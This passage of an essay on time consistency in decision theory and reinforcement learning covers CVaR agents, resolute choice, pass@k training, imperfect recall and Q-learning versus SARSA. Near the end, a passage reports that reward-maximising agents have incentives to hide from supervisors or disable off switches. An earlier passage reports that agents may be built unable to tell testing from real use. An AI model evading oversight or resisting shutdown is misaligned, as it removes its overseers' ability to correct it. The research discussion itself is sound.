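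Indifference to discounting excludes some natural objectives, such as exponential utilities. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) removes this condition for games of known length by letting the policy depend on the date as well as the stock. The agent can also use other forms of discounting, such as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *t* days away has the weight 1/(1 + *t*). Someone who discounts this way prefers $1 today to $1.10 tomorrow, because the later amount is worth only $0.55 today. If the same choice is a year away, they would rather wait the extra day, but if they apply the formula afresh when the year is up, they take the $1 after all. The paper's agent keeps counting from the original start, so the extra day still reduces the weight by less than 0.3 per cent, and the agent waits as planned. The date lets the agent keep to its original plan, as the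 target does for risk.

### Storing a risk level instead of a running total

A running total of reward can take any value, and many researchers considered it impractical to learn a policy for every value. In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed storing a risk level between 0 and 1 instead. Later researchers built on this method until Hau and colleagues found counterexamples in 2023. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) explains why the method fails.

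The method rewrites CVaR as the lowest average obtainable by multiplying each outcome's probability by a weight of at most 1/α, with the probabilities still summing to 1. The agent can assign these weights one stage at a time. If it gives a next state the weight ξ, it evaluates that state at the level α·ξ. In the two-stage example at α = 0.9, the lowest average comes from giving the second stage a weight of two thirds, so the agent evaluates that stage at the level 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, which is the right level for that game.

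The calculation is correct for a fixed plan. It can be wrong when the agent uses the level to choose its actions, because the plan and the weights that produce the lowest average then depend on each other.

A variation on the two-stage game shows the failure. The first stage leads with equal probability to a sure 3,500 or to the usual choice between 3,000 and the gamble. The table gives the CVaR of each plan, and the value the method calculates, for two starting levels.

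| Starting level | Safe plan | Risky plan | Value calculated by the method | Level it assigns to the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3,167 | 3,133 | 3,233 | 0.8 |
| 0.85 | 3,206 | 3,235 | 3,265 | 0.8 |

The safe plan is better from a starting level of 0.75 and the risky plan is better from 0.85, but the agent reaches the choice with a level of 0.8 in both cases. A policy that sees only this level must choose the same way in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. The method also calculates a higher value than any plan achieves. The two options are equally good at level 0.8, but that level is wrong for both plans. From a starting level of 0.75, the correct level is 1 for the safe plan, whose second-stage outcome is the worst in the game, and 0.5 for the risky plan. An agent that carries a target avoids these problems because its target is 3,500 in one case and 4,000 in the other.

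Godbout and Durand prove that the calculated value is never below the true CVaR of the resulting policy. They attribute the gap to conflicts of this kind, where different parts of the calculation require different risk levels. They also construct an environment in which no policy based on the risk level is optimal for every starting level, so they advise designers to train a separate policy for each risk level of interest. A policy that depends on the amount still needed can serve all levels, because α affects only the initial target.

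### The dispute over resolute choice

Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. Johanna Thoma describes his position in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018). McClennen agrees that an agent does badly by its own standards if it pays to bind itself, but he argues that it can avoid paying without giving up its preferences, by choosing the best plan at the start and then carrying it out.

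Gustafsson objects to several accounts of what carrying out the plan involves. The simplest is that the agent acts against its present preference, which Gustafsson considers irrational because an agent's preferences should already include everything it cares about. The agent may reply that following the plan gives it better prospects than it would have had without one. This was a good reason to adopt the plan, but when the agent reaches the later choice, the alternative is to deviate, which it prefers.

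Another answer is that the agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan, and so is no longer tempted. Gustafsson replies that if an agent must change its preferences to escape exploitation, the original preferences still look irrational. A third answer is that adopting a plan makes the agent unable to deviate, but people who have made a plan can ordinarily still break it. Gustafsson adds that both answers give the agent an extra option at the start, to change its preferences or bind itself, which the original decision problem did not contain. If the agent loses enough by taking that option, it will not take it, and the exploitation works again.

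Finally, the agent might care about having kept to its plan. Gustafsson doubts that it is rational to care about this for its own sake, because having made a decision earlier does not by itself give the agent a reason to act on it now. He likewise treats the wish not to have been exploited as concern for a sunk cost.

Thoma's reply starts from the premise that an agent is instrumentally rational if it pursues its ends well, whatever those ends are. What the agent should do therefore depends on which of its attitudes count as ends. If its ends are its preferences among the prospects now open to it, the step-by-step agent is right to gamble at the second stage, and its earlier plan gives it no reason to do otherwise. If its ends are its preferences among the prospects it faced at the start, it should take the 3,000, and it is not irrational to ignore its present preference. Hammond's argument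 requires the agent to satisfy both standards, but Thoma finds no single account of an agent's ends that supports both.

She also thinks that anyone who wants general principles of rational choice should reject both accounts. If a liking for certainty can be an end in itself, an agent could rationally choose a sure outcome that is worse than everything a gamble might bring. Thoma therefore considers the view that only outcomes count as ends. On this view, paying to cancel the swap is a clear mistake, because the agent could have acted in a way that left it with more in every outcome. But a preference between gambles is then only a view about means, and the agent's ends may not determine which means is better. Suppose the Cookie Monster cares only about how many cookies it gets and can exchange 40 cookies for an even chance of 100. Thoma thinks it can be rational either to accept or to refuse.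 An agent can therefore rationally act against such a preference to avoid a certain loss, as long as the risk is not extreme.

Gustafsson and Thoma disagree about how much weight an agent's preferences between gambles should carry. Gustafsson counts these preferences among the things an agent cares about, so acting against them defeats the agent's purposes. Thoma's view permits resolute choice but doesn't favor it over other ways of avoiding the loss, such as refusing to pay and then gambling at the second stage. If outcomes are the agent's only ends, the CVaR ranking that produced the plan reflects just one of many acceptable attitudes to risk.

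### Whether the objections apply to an agent with a target

At the second stage, a program that carries a target of 3,000 compares an average shortfall of 0 for the 3,000 with one of 600 for the gamble, and takes the 3,000. It would prefer the gamble only if it searched for a new target at that point, which it doesn't do. Gustafsson understands a preference as a disposition to rank options in a certain way when one compares them. If a program can have preferences in this sense, this one prefers the 3,000 at this stage, so the objection about acting against one's preference doesn't apply to it.

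Gustafsson's objection to changing one's preferences fits better. The agent ranks whole plans by CVaR when it chooses a target, then maximises an expected utility. It therefore avoids exploitation within the game by behaving as independence requires, and Gustafsson could count this as a success for the money-pump argument. The agent still violates independence, but only when it sets the target, because different games lead to different targets.

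Gustafsson's point about an extra option is less persuasive here because the program sets its target as part of its own computation, before it makes any move in the game. Someone could charge the program for its memory, and in the two-stage example a charge above 56 would leave it with less than the 444 that the step-by-step agent gets without memory. But some agents that satisfy independence also need memory. The square-root agent needs to know its past gains, and a high enough charge could make it abandon its best plan too. Being vulnerable to such a charge therefore isn't a sign of irrational preferences.

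A harder objection is that the reason for the target no longer applies at the second stage. The agent aims for 3,000 rather than 4,000 because the game had a 0.75 chance of ending at 0, and that risk has now passed. Thoma suggests that Machina, who thinks a past risk can still matter, would accept a target that depends on one. But Thoma finds it intuitively implausible that preferences about the prospects an agent faced at the start should still define its ends.

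A designer may have a more practical reason to want the agent to keep its original target. Suppose 1,000 copies of the agent play the game. On average, 750 end at 0 and 250 reach the second stage. If all 250 take the 3,000, the worst 900 results consist of 750 zeros and 150 payments of 3,000, an average of 500. If they all gamble, about 200 win, and the worst 900 results consist of 800 zeros and 100 payments of 4,000, an average of 444. Each copy at the second stage can ignore the early ending because it has already avoided it, but a designer responsible for the worst results of the whole group must still count the 750 copies that ended at 0.

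This is the designer's reason, and it weakens if the game is played only once. It also depends on where the game begins. If an engineer restarts the program at the second stage and lets it search again, the program sets a target of 4,000 and gambles. The designer can rule this out in a game with a fixed beginning. A system that runs continuously has no natural starting point, so how cautious it is depends partly on when someone last reset its target.

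## Agents trained on the score of whole episodes

The agents so far choose by comparing values they compute for their options. Policy-gradient training does not use such values. The agent's policy is a function with adjustable parameters, usually a neural network, that outputs a probability for each action. The training program runs an episode (one complete play of the game), scores the result, and adjusts the parameters to make the actions taken more likely if the score was good and less likely if it was bad. Developers train many language models this way. The episode is the model's answer, each action is a word or part of a word, and another program may score the answer by checking whether it is correct.

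### The update

The simplest version, known as REINFORCE, changes the parameters θ after an action *a* in state *s* by the rule

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability of the action, ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action more likely, G is the return, and α is the learning rate.

Suppose that one parameter sets the log-odds of gambling at the second stage of the two-stage example, and that the agent currently gambles half the time. Leaving out α, a win moves the parameter 4,000 × 0.5 = 2,000 towards gambling, a loss doesn't move it, and taking the 3,000 moves it 1,500 away from gambling. The average movement is only 50 towards gambling, so learning is noisy. Designers reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline from the return, such as the average return of 3,100. A win then moves the parameter 450 towards gambling,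 and a loss moves it 1,550 away. Taking the 3,000 moves it 50 towards gambling, because 3,000 is 100 below the baseline. The average movement is still 50 towards gambling.

That is the average when the agent faces the choice alone (case 1). It falls to 12.5 per episode in the other three cases. In case 2, this is because the agent acts in only a quarter of episodes. In cases 3 and 4 it always acts, but the options differ by 50 on average instead of 200. The direction is the same in all four cases, so the agent learns to gamble in each, but more slowly in the last three.

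A prize on the closed branch can also slow learning. If the game pays 50,000 when it ends at the first stage, and the baseline is the average over all episodes, the baseline rises to about 38,000. Every result at the second stage is then below the baseline, so each update there makes the action just taken less likely. The average update doesn't change, but individual updates are noisier, so the agent needs more episodes to learn.

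### Which premises the score builds in

Training selects a policy by its results measured from the start of the decision tree. When the trained agent reaches the second stage, it draws an action from its learned probabilities and need not evaluate anything. Its plan and its action come from the same parameters, so it is dynamically consistent if training has found the best policy.

Reduction holds when the score depends only on the final total, because splitting one draw into two stages doesn't change the distribution of totals. It would no longer hold if the designer added a penalty for bad news after each stage.

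History-independence depends on the kind of score. If each episode gets its own number, such as the total or its square root, training maximises the average of that number, which is expected utility. Static CVaR scores the whole distribution of totals, so the training program must estimate it from a batch of episodes. Let *p* be the probability that the agent gambles at the second stage. At α = 0.9, the agent's CVaR from the start is 500 − 167*p* when *p* is below 0.5 and 389 + 56*p* when *p* is above 0.5. It is lowest, at 417, when *p* is 0.5.

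What an agent learns from gradient training can depend on where it starts. With the same objective, an agent that begins by gambling 40 per cent of the time learns to take the 3,000, and one that begins at 60 per cent learns to gamble. If they train on the second-stage choice alone, both learn to gamble. The first agent therefore makes the same choices as the agent that carries a target.

*Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues, 2020) proves that a form of gradient training reaches the best policy for a large class of scores that are not sums of rewards. The score must be a concave function of how often the agent takes each action in each state, meaning that a blend of two policies' frequencies never scores below the same weighted average of their scores. The paper's examples include scores that reward an agent for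 visiting many different states or for imitating a demonstration. The guarantee doesn't cover CVaR in the two-stage game, because an even blend of the two plans scores less than either one.

### Adding a critic

Waiting for the end of each episode makes learning slow, so designers often train a second function, called a critic, to estimate the value of intermediate states. If the critic only supplies a baseline, its errors add noise but leave the average update unchanged. If its estimate for the next state replaces the score from the rest of the episode, as in actor–critic methods, the policy depends on the critic's accuracy, and training again relies on evaluations at individual nodes.

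An accurate critic doesn't change which policy is best when the score is the average return, but it can change the objective for other scores. If the designer of the CVaR agent trains a critic to estimate the CVaR of the remaining reward, the critic assigns a higher value to the gamble than to the 3,000 at the second stage. The agent then becomes the step-by-step agent described earlier, even if it started at 40 per cent and would have learned the better plan from whole episodes.

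Zhang and colleagues point out that for general scores the Bellman equation fails and the value function is not well defined. The value of a state then depends on what the policy does elsewhere. A designer who wants a critic can choose an objective with a well-defined value function, such as nested CVaR, or add the running total and a target to the state.

### Several attempts at one problem

Someone who asks a language model to solve a hard problem may request several answers and keep one that works. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) gives this as a reason to train on the results of several attempts together. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* independent samples is correct. If each sample is correct with probability *p*, then

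pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

On a single problem this rises with *p*, so the policy with the highest chance of success on one attempt is also best for several. When the policy cannot tell which of several situations it is in, the best policy for one attempt may not be best for several. Suppose exactly one of two answers, A and B, is right, each is equally likely to be, and the model gives two samples.

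| How the model answers | One sample succeeds | At least one of two succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Always A, or always B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One coin toss settles both samples | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A separate coin toss for each sample | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| One sample of each answer | 0.5 | 1 |

With a separate coin toss for each sample, both samples are wrong a quarter of the time, whichever answer is right. The mixture therefore scores 0.75, while A and B each score 0.5. An agent that satisfied independence over single samples would be indifferent between A, B and any mixture of them, so preferring the mixture violates independence.

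It can also produce a full reversal. Let A be right with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. If both attempts reach the answer, always giving A scores 0.60, and giving A 60 per cent of the time scores 0.76. Suppose instead that each attempt independently breaks down with probability 0.75 before it reaches the answer. Always giving A then scores 0.2625, and the mixture scores 0.2425. Both attempts reach the answer only one time in sixteen, so there is seldom a second answer to make up for a wrong first one. A model trained on whole attempts learns to mix its answers when there is no earlier risk of a breakdown, and to give A when there is.

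In practice, the training method gives a sample credit that depends on the other samples. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, derive a rule for rewarding *n* samples when any *k* of them might be the ones scored. A correct sample gets *k*/*n*, and an incorrect one gets *k*/*n* times the estimated chance that *k* − 1 of the others would include a correct answer. If one of four samples is correct and *k* is 2, the correct one gets 0.5 and each incorrect one gets about 0.17.

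They also extend the method to scores other than right and wrong by counting only the best of the *k* scores. In a toy problem, the agent makes noisy guesses and controls only their average. The reward rises as a guess approaches 1 and drops to zero beyond it. With a larger *k*, the agent should take more risk and set the average closer to 1, because more guesses will overshoot but only the best one counts.

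Walder and Karkhanis tested the method on a benchmark of mathematics problems. Training Google's Gemma2-9B model for *k* = 8 instead of *k* = 1 raised its pass@8 from 37.1 to 42.6 per cent and lowered its pass@1 from 22.2 to 20.7. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, pass@8 likewise rose from 55.4 to 59.0 and pass@1 fell from 51.2 to 48.6.

Pass@1 may fall because the model spreads its answers over several possibilities. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers another explanation, that pass@k changes how much each problem counts in training. Each problem is weighted by the slope of the formula above, *k*(1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1). At *k* = 8, a problem that the model solves 10 per cent of the time has a weight of 3.8, compared with 0.06 for one that it solves half the time. All problems share the same parameters, so an update that helps with the hard ones can hurt performance on the others.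 The benchmark scores alone aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

### Treating the set of attempts as the outcome

The violation disappears if the whole set of samples is treated as the outcome. A set is worth 1 if it contains a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and pass@k is the average of these values, so the agent maximises expected utility over sets. Using one coin toss to decide both samples gives a true mixture of "both A" and "both B", which scores 0.5, as independence requires. Using a separate toss for each sample can also give one A and one B, a set that neither "both A" nor "both B" can produce.

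Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) formalize this redescription in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*. They use the term "set reinforcement learning" for objectives that score sets of episodes, when no fixed score for single episodes would give the same average under every policy. The average reward of a set doesn't qualify, because scoring each episode by its own reward gives the same average. Pass@2 qualifies because it can make a mixture of A and B better than both, while under any score for single answers the mixture's value lies between theirs.

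The designer chose to score the set, so this redescription is not an excuse made up afterwards. Whether it fits depends on the user. Someone who reads only the first answer, or can't recognise a correct one, gets little from a varied set, and a model trained for *k* = 8 does worse for them.

Hamid and colleagues are mainly concerned that training on single episodes can leave a model repeating a few successful answers and neglecting other approaches. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) likewise describes diversity as the primary aim of pass@k training. Hamid and colleagues multiply the average reward of a set of episodes by a measure of the set's variety, and give every episode in it the same credit. In simulated grid worlds, their agents solved more tasks than agents trained in the standard way, and also covered more tasks when allowed several attempts.

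Their algorithm also restores the environment to states in the middle of an episode and samples a new set of continuations from each. This treats all the attempts as having reached that state. With pass@2 as the score, the same procedure would favour the 60–40 mixture in the example with breakdowns, although choosing A every time is better for a user whose attempts start from the beginning. The same mismatch arises when an agent applies CVaR afresh at a node. It matters less if the designer wants variety to aid exploration, as Hamid and colleagues do. They also note that the algorithm can work without these restarts.

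### The absent-minded driver

Two samples from one model can't depend on each other, so they must follow the same probabilities. A single agent is similarly constrained if it meets the same situation twice and can't remember the first time. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the standard example. A driver has to take the second exit from a highway to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel worth 1. At either exit, the driver can't remember whether he has already passed one, so he can't tell which exit it is.

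A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. If the driver continues with probability *p* at each intersection, the average is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

The best *p* is 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. Randomising helps only if the driver does it at each intersection. If the driver instead tosses a coin once before the trip to choose between always exiting and always continuing, the expected payoff is 0.5. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an expected-utility maximiser never needs to randomise unless it can return to the same situation without knowing it.

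Now suppose the driver reaches an intersection and reconsiders. Someone who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the second intersection two thirds as often as the first, so the driver believes with probability 0.6 that this is the first. If the driver now picks a new *p* for this intersection and any later one, the expected payoff is

0.6 · (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4 · (4 − 3*p*)

The plan of 2/3 gives 1.6, but the best choice is now *p* = 1/3, which gives 1.8. The driver wants to abandon the plan, although the driver's tastes and information about the road haven't changed since the start. If the driver switches to 1/3 at every intersection, the average payoff for the trip drops from 4/3 to 1. The only probability the driver would not want to change at an intersection is 4/9, which yields 32/27, or about 1.19.

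The calculation assumes that the driver will also use the new *p* at the next intersection but did not use it at the last one. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a driver who changes only the present action and takes behaviour at the other intersection as given. Exiting is then worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a reply to their article, argues that the considerations at the planning and action stages differ but that there is no paradox or inconsistency. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) cites the general result from that exchange, which is that every strategy that is best when planning is also optimal at the moment of action when other actions are held fixed.

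Piccione and Rubinstein find both ways of reasoning intuitive and neither universally valid, but they have no doubt that a driver who can commit should commit to continuing with probability 2/3. Policy-gradient training scores whole trips and gradually moves the probability of continuing to 2/3, without settling the dispute between the two ways of reasoning.

The driver's preferences satisfy independence throughout. Piccione and Rubinstein note that when an agent has perfect memory, a strategy is optimal if and only if the agent would never have reason to change it later. In that case, defenders of the dynamic-choice argument can treat an abandoned plan as a sign of faulty preferences. But an agent with imperfect memory may abandon a plan only because of what it has forgotten and how it reasons about its other actions.

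### What training finds when memory is limited

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects this reasoning to gradient methods. It considers an agent that checks, in each situation it can distinguish, whether it would gain by deviating once and following its policy at all other times. A policy passes this test exactly when the gradient of the average score gives no direction of improvement. Gradient training looks for such policies.

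A policy can pass the test without being the best one. Suppose an agent chooses left or right, forgets its choice, and chooses again. Two lefts score 1, two rights score 2, and a mismatch scores 0. If the agent always goes left, changing either choice alone lowers the score to 0. Training that begins with a 20 per cent chance of going right at each choice will settle on left, because making right more likely at one choice helps only if the agent goes right at the other more than a third of the time. An agent that remembered its first choice would learn to match it, and could then discover that starting with right scores higher.

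Finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all large problems of this kind efficiently. Tewolde and colleagues tried a commercial solver that guarantees the best answer, and it failed on all but tiny problems. Among faster methods, regret matching, a technique from game theory, usually converged far sooner than gradient descent on their 61 test problems and reached values at least as high.

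They also give reasons to build agents that forget. An evaluator may not want an agent to know whether it is being tested or in real use, and a medical system may have to delete what it learned about patients it rejected. Several programs that share a goal but cannot communicate are equivalent to one forgetful agent.

### Policies with a truncated context

A language model can work only from the text in its context, and the software running it on a long task may delete the oldest part of that text. Whatever the model's preferences, its policy must then treat two moments alike if the remaining text is the same at both.

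Under such a limit, a random policy can be much better than any fixed action. *Policy Search* (Parr 2024) reproduces a textbook example in which an agent loses 1 point for every step it takes along a corridor of three cells that look identical to it. "Right" and "left" have swapped effects in the middle cell. An agent that goes right with probability 0.59 takes about 11.6 steps on average. An agent that favours one direction but chooses at random 10 per cent of the time takes more than 44 steps if it favours right and more than 82 if it favours left. A tester who saw the first agent respond differently to the same input might wrongly conclude that it had no stable preferences.

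Forgetting can cause trouble even when no situation repeats. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) distinguishes forgetfulness, where an agent loses information between distinct decisions, from absent-mindedness, where it can't tell whether it has already made a decision. In an example of forgetfulness adapted from Piccione and Rubinstein, an agent sees a coin land and may stop or go on. Stopping gives a reward of 2 after heads and 0 after tails. If the agent goes on, it must later name the side that landed, for a reward of 3 if it is right, but by then the result is no longer in its context. The best plan is to stop after heads, go on after tails, and always name tails, which gives an average reward of 2.5. After seeing heads, the agent would do better to go on and name heads. But when it has to name the side, it won't remember changing its plan, so it will name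 tails and get nothing.

An agent trained on whole episodes learns to stop after heads because continuing has scored badly. An agent that reconsiders at each step and assumes it will remember its new plan continues and loses the payoff of 2. Letting it write a note changes the problem, because the note restores the missing information. Piccione and Rubinstein exclude such aids. A reliable count of intersections would raise their driver's average payoff from 4/3 to 4.

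Reconsidering can also expose a forgetful agent to exploitation. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and the agent faces a decision once after heads and twice after tails, without remembering the first time. At each decision, someone offers a bet that pays 1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses 1 if it landed tails. An agent that considers heads and tails equally likely accepts every time. It gains 1.10 after heads and loses 2 after tails, an average loss of 0.45. Piccione and Rubinstein's preferred rule, which counts how often each situation occurs, gives heads a probability of one third, so an agent using it refuses. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) cites research on which combinations of belief rule and decision theory avoid such losses. A policy trained on the total from each episode can learn to refuse without a belief rule, provided that training included the bet and counted both losses.

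## Agents that plan ahead, replan, or look only one step ahead

An agent trained on the scores of whole episodes can act well without predicting anything, but one that compares its options before acting usually needs to predict its own behaviour. This is because the value of an option depends on what the agent does next. Money-pump arguments assume that the agent predicts its behaviour correctly, which requires it to know which choices it will face and what it will choose.

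Gustafsson gives an example in which the agent does not know about later offers. A new professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate one at $5,500, the associate one to an assistant one at $6,000, and the assistant one to the full one. The professor starts with the full professorship, and the dean offers one swap at a time for $20 each. After three swaps, the professor has the original contract back and is $60 poorer. Even a professor who could predict every response to every offer would lose the money, because the dean does not mention the later offers. A professor who knew about all three would foresee accepting the third, so they would refuse the second and keep the assistant professorship, having paid only $20.

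### A fee for a binding choice

The agent that applies CVaR at 0.9 afresh at every step illustrates the effect of foresight. At the start of the two-stage game, it values the 3,000 at 500 and the gamble at 444, but at the second stage it prefers the gamble. Suppose someone offers at the start to bind it to the 3,000 for a fee of 10, which it pays however the game ends. Accepting is then worth 490. The table compares versions of this agent with the agent that carries a target.

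| Agent | What it expects to do if it declines | Value of declining | Pays the fee | Choice at the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | take the 3,000 | 500 | no | gamble |
| Unaware that the gamble will be available | take the 3,000 | 500 | no | gamble |
| Sophisticated | gamble | 444 | yes | 3,000 |
| Sophisticated, but gives the gamble only an even chance of being available | gamble if it can | 417 | yes | 3,000 |
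| Carries a target of 3,000 | take the 3,000 | 500 | no | 3,000 |

The naive agent and the unaware agent behave alike until a tester tells them about the gamble. After that, the unaware agent may start to pay the fee, while the naive agent still declines it.

Uncertainty about the later choice can make a binding offer more attractive. An agent that is sure the gamble will be available would pay up to 56, while one that thinks this is only 50% likely would pay up to 83. In the second case, the overall chance of winning 4,000 is exactly 0.10, so the whole prize falls in the best tenth of outcomes, which CVaR at 0.9 leaves out.

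The sophisticated agent's prospect is worth 490 by its initial standards, compared with 444 for the naive agent's. But the agent with a target makes the same choice as the sophisticated agent without paying.

### Q-learning and SARSA

A Q-learner's update assumes that its next action will be the one with the highest value in its table. While it is still exploring, it sometimes does something else. SARSA, whose name stands for state, action, reward, state, action, is a similar method that uses the action the agent actually takes next, *a*′:

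Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α · [*r* + γ · Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

The cliff-walking experiment is the usual way to compare Q-learning and SARSA. An agent crosses a grid from a start to a goal, with a cliff along the direct route. Each move gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. Both agents explore by acting at random 10 per cent of the time. Over 500 episodes, the Q-learner learned the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and occasionally fell off. SARSA learned a longer path further from the edge and collected more reward per episode.

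With four possible moves, an agent beside the cliff steps off by accident about one time in forty, which lowers its reward by an average of 2.5 per move. Walking one row further away adds only two moves to the trip. Unlike Q-learning, SARSA includes these accidents in its values. If the designer gradually reduces exploration to zero, both agents end up on the short path, so the Q-learner's forecast of its own behavior is wrong only during training.

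The same difference appears in the two-stage game when both agents maximise the average return. An agent that explores 10 per cent of the time takes the 3,000 in 5 per cent of its visits to the second stage. A Q-learner still values the start at 800, whereas SARSA values it at 797.50 and would pay up to 2.50 to bind itself to the gamble. Paying for a binding choice shows only that an agent expects to depart from its best plan, possibly through its own random errors. It is not by itself evidence that the agent violates independence, since SARSA's preferences satisfy independence here.

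Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study agents whose chosen actions may be changed, for example by a supervisor who intervenes or a faulty motor. They prove that Q-learning learns the policy that would be best if its actions were never changed. SARSA takes the changes into account if its update uses the action that was carried out. If the update draws the next action from the agent's own policy, SARSA ignores the changes, as Q-learning does. Both forms of SARSA learn about the policy they are following, so doing so is not enough to make a method account for the changes. Earlier researchers had used this property to explain why SARSA differs from Q-learning, which learns about another policy. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes a correction that has a similar effect, making SARSA learn as if its policy had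 not changed.

An agent that wrongly leaves interventions out of its forecasts can be useful, because it has no incentive to hide from its supervisor or disable an off switch. But it also has no incentive to avoid damaging itself. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward produce agents with incentives to do all three.

### Forecasts that the agent cannot carry out

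An agent's forecast can also include a combination of actions that the agent cannot carry out. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) calls the resulting error delusional bias. It occurs when a limited number of parameters set the values of many states. Each Q-learning update assumes that the agent will take the best action at the next state, without checking whether any single setting of the parameters would produce all the actions assumed across updates.

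In their example, an agent moves through four states in a row and can continue or stop in each. Continuing from the last state earns 2. Stopping in the first state earns 0.3 and usually ends the game, but with probability 0.1 it takes the agent straight to the last state. Stopping elsewhere earns nothing. An agent with a table that stored a separate value for each action in each state would continue throughout and earn 2. The agent in the example has only two parameters, and one of them, θ, sets the value of continuing to 0.8θ in the second state and −θ in the third. Stopping in either of those states has a value of 0, so the agent would need a positive θ to continue in the second and a negative θ to continue in the third, and it can't do both. Its best policy is to stop in the first state and continue if it reaches the last, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 on average.

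Q-learning finds a policy that earns only 0.3. A negative θ makes continuing from the third state look valuable, and the update passes that value back to the second state, where matching it would require a positive θ. The updates push θ in opposite directions until it settles at about −0.235. θ also determines the agent's estimate of the value of collecting the 2 in the last state. That estimate is 0.235, lower than its estimate of 0.279 for stopping there, so the agent stops.

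A naive chooser plans an action that it could take but will not want to take, whereas the Q-learner in this example relies on a plan that none of its possible policies could carry out. Lu and colleagues correct this bias by storing separate values for each compatible set of later actions. They prove that their method finds the best policy the agent can represent, but it is too slow for large problems. *ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) instead penalises a network when its current preferences conflict with the actions that earlier updates assumed. This improved the scores of deep Q-learning agents on a number of Atari games, sometimes by a large margin, which suggests that the bias matters outside small examples. A larger network does not remove the bias entirely, because any network of fixed size cannot represent some combinations of choices.

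Such an agent can even do better by looking less far ahead. Lu and colleagues construct a problem in which training with a discount factor of 0, which counts only the immediate reward, produces a better policy than training with a factor of 1, even though they judge both policies by total undiscounted reward.

### Replanning over a short horizon

Model-predictive control is a common method for operating robots and industrial plants. At every step, the controller uses a model of its environment to find the best actions for the next few steps, carries out the first one, observes the result and plans again. It predicts that it will follow the rest of the current plan, although it usually replaces that plan before carrying it out.

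Replanning does not always change the plan. If a plan covers the whole task, specifies a response to every possible event and maximises the average return under a correct model, a new search finds nothing better. Many controllers instead plan a single fixed sequence of actions and revise it as they learn the outcomes of chance events. These revisions result from new information rather than a change in the agent's preferences.

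A horizon that moves forward with the agent causes more trouble. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example in which an agent can collect a reward now or wait. The reward is 1/2 at first, 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two, and so on. An agent that looks two steps ahead plans to wait once and collect 2/3. After that step, the 3/4 is within its horizon, so it waits again. It keeps waiting forever and earns nothing. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 waits two steps and collects the 3/4, because the discounted value peaks there, at about 0.61.

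The two-step agent knows the problem within its horizon but mispredicts its own next action. If it knew it would wait again, it would collect the 1/2 at once. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes time inconsistency in general as bad planning by an agent that "incorrectly anticipates her own actions". That description fits the two-step agent, but predicting its actions correctly would not remove the conflict between what it wants now and what it will want later.

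Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent's plans stay consistent in every environment exactly when the relative weights it gives to any two future dates never change. A fixed end date and a constant discount factor per step both meet this condition, but a moving horizon does not. They also show that small departures from the condition, such as rounding errors in the discount factor, lead to only small losses. Game programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead also have a moving horizon, but Lattimore and Hutter suggest that serious failures are rare because few games reward endless delay.

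With other objectives, replanning can change the plan even when the horizon covers the whole task. A controller that maximises the CVaR of the remaining reward behaves like the naive agent in the fee example. For such problems, Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, prefer a sophisticated policy, in which no single choice could be improved given the choices that follow. Their algorithm works backwards from the last decision, fixing later choices before it evaluates earlier ones.

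They offer two reasons for preferring this to committing to the best initial plan. The first is that the environment may not develop as the agent expected, so a designer may want the agent to reconsider. This reason applies only to events outside the agent's model, because an initial plan can include responses to everything the model allows for. The second is that the best initial plan is often hard to compute, but this depends on the objective. For static CVaR, an agent can find the best initial plan by adding a target to its state.

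### Tree search with a learned value

A planner can account for what happens after its search stops by estimating the value of the positions it has reached. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, explores promising sequences of moves and uses a neural network to evaluate the positions they lead to. DeepMind trained the network to predict the final results of the games AlphaZero played against itself.

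Within the search tree, the program predicts that both sides will play the moves the search favours. Beyond the tree, its predictions are based on how earlier versions of the program played, including their random exploratory moves. The network resembles SARSA in this respect, and it may underestimate positions in which the current version would play better than earlier versions did.

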